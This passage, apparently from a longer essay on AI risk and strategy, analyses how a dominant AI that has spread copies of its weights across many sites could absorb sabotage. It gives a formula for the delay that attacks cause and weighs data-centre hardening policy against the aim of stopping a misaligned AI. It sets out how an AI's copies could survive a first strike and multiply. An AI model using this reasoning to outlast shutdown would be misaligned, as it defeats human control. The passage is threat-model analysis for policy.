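A training run is an unusually fragile target because thousands of chips have to work together for months, and the loss of one building or power line can stop it. After training, the weights fit on a few drives, and each copy can run without the others. An attack that would have stopped the project during training may then destroy only one of many sites.

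For a network that keeps growing, it is possible to convert damage into delay. If the network doubles in strength every T days, destroying a fraction f of it sets it back by

delay = T × log₂(1 / (1 − f)).

When T is 30 days, destroying 60% of the network delays the AI by about 40 days. If the AI has 100 sites of equal size, losing one sets it back about ten hours. Bombing a project's only data centre might delay the project for as long as it takes to build another.

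Delaney's standard would be demanding after the AI had spread. By the same formula, a challenger would have to destroy more than 98% of this network to set it back by 180 days. That much damage would have been decisive in the earlier example, where the AI lost if its strength fell below 10%. Evidence that saboteurs could delay an unfinished project by six months is therefore no reason to think they could do so much damage to a finished one.

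The attackers also want different things. A state that delays its rival can use the time to catch up or negotiate. It can begin with small attacks and pause to see whether the rival gives way, and Delaney notes that this escalation would help show where the state's limits lie. A challenger whose only exploit depends on surprise cannot give such warnings. It also gains little from a delay unless it recovers or finds new exploits faster than the AI does.

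But methods for delaying projects could still help in a longer fight. A dominant AI would need new chips to grow, and perhaps large training runs to improve itself. In the earlier example, the challenger couldn't win with any number of strikes. If sabotaging the AI's chip factories cut its growth between strikes from a factor of 2.5 to 1.5, the challenger could win with four. The commenter also counts stealing a model's weights as sabotage, because it narrows a rival's lead. The theft would also give the challenger a copy to practise its exploits on.

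### Surviving the first blow

Nuclear strategists have long studied the disarming first strike, a single attack that leaves an enemy unable to respond. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not make such a strike reliable against a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could never rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep key systems off any network and find other ways to deliver its warheads.

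A dominant AI could protect its sites and backups in much the same way, and the challenger would be just as unable to rehearse. The comparison isn't exact, because a nuclear power can deter its enemies with a handful of surviving warheads, while an AI with a handful of surviving copies would still have to rebuild, and would have time to do so only if the challenger failed to find them. But unlike a warhead, a surviving copy can multiply wherever it finds enough chips.

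Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter its rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They draw on the Cold War, when the superpowers' rivalry became more stable as each side gained confidence that it could absorb an attack and still respond. They want the country to avoid disaster whatever course the race to advanced AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. An enemy also has less reason to strike first if the target will survive.

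Their advice could make a misaligned AI harder to stop. If the AI arose in data centres that its makers had hardened against foreign attack, anyone trying to stop it would have to overcome those same defences. Delaney's policy suggestions reflect this conflict. For people who favour mutual sabotage, he lists building data centres in remote places, where others could destroy them with less loss of life, and stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity. For people who would rather see the United States race ahead, he lists hardening the sites and spreading out the training.

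Making the rest of society more resilient involves less of this trade-off. Water systems that people can run by hand, or hospitals that can work offline, do little to protect an AI's copies. They would also make the drastic options that Vermeer examined easier to use, because those options would weaken people less.
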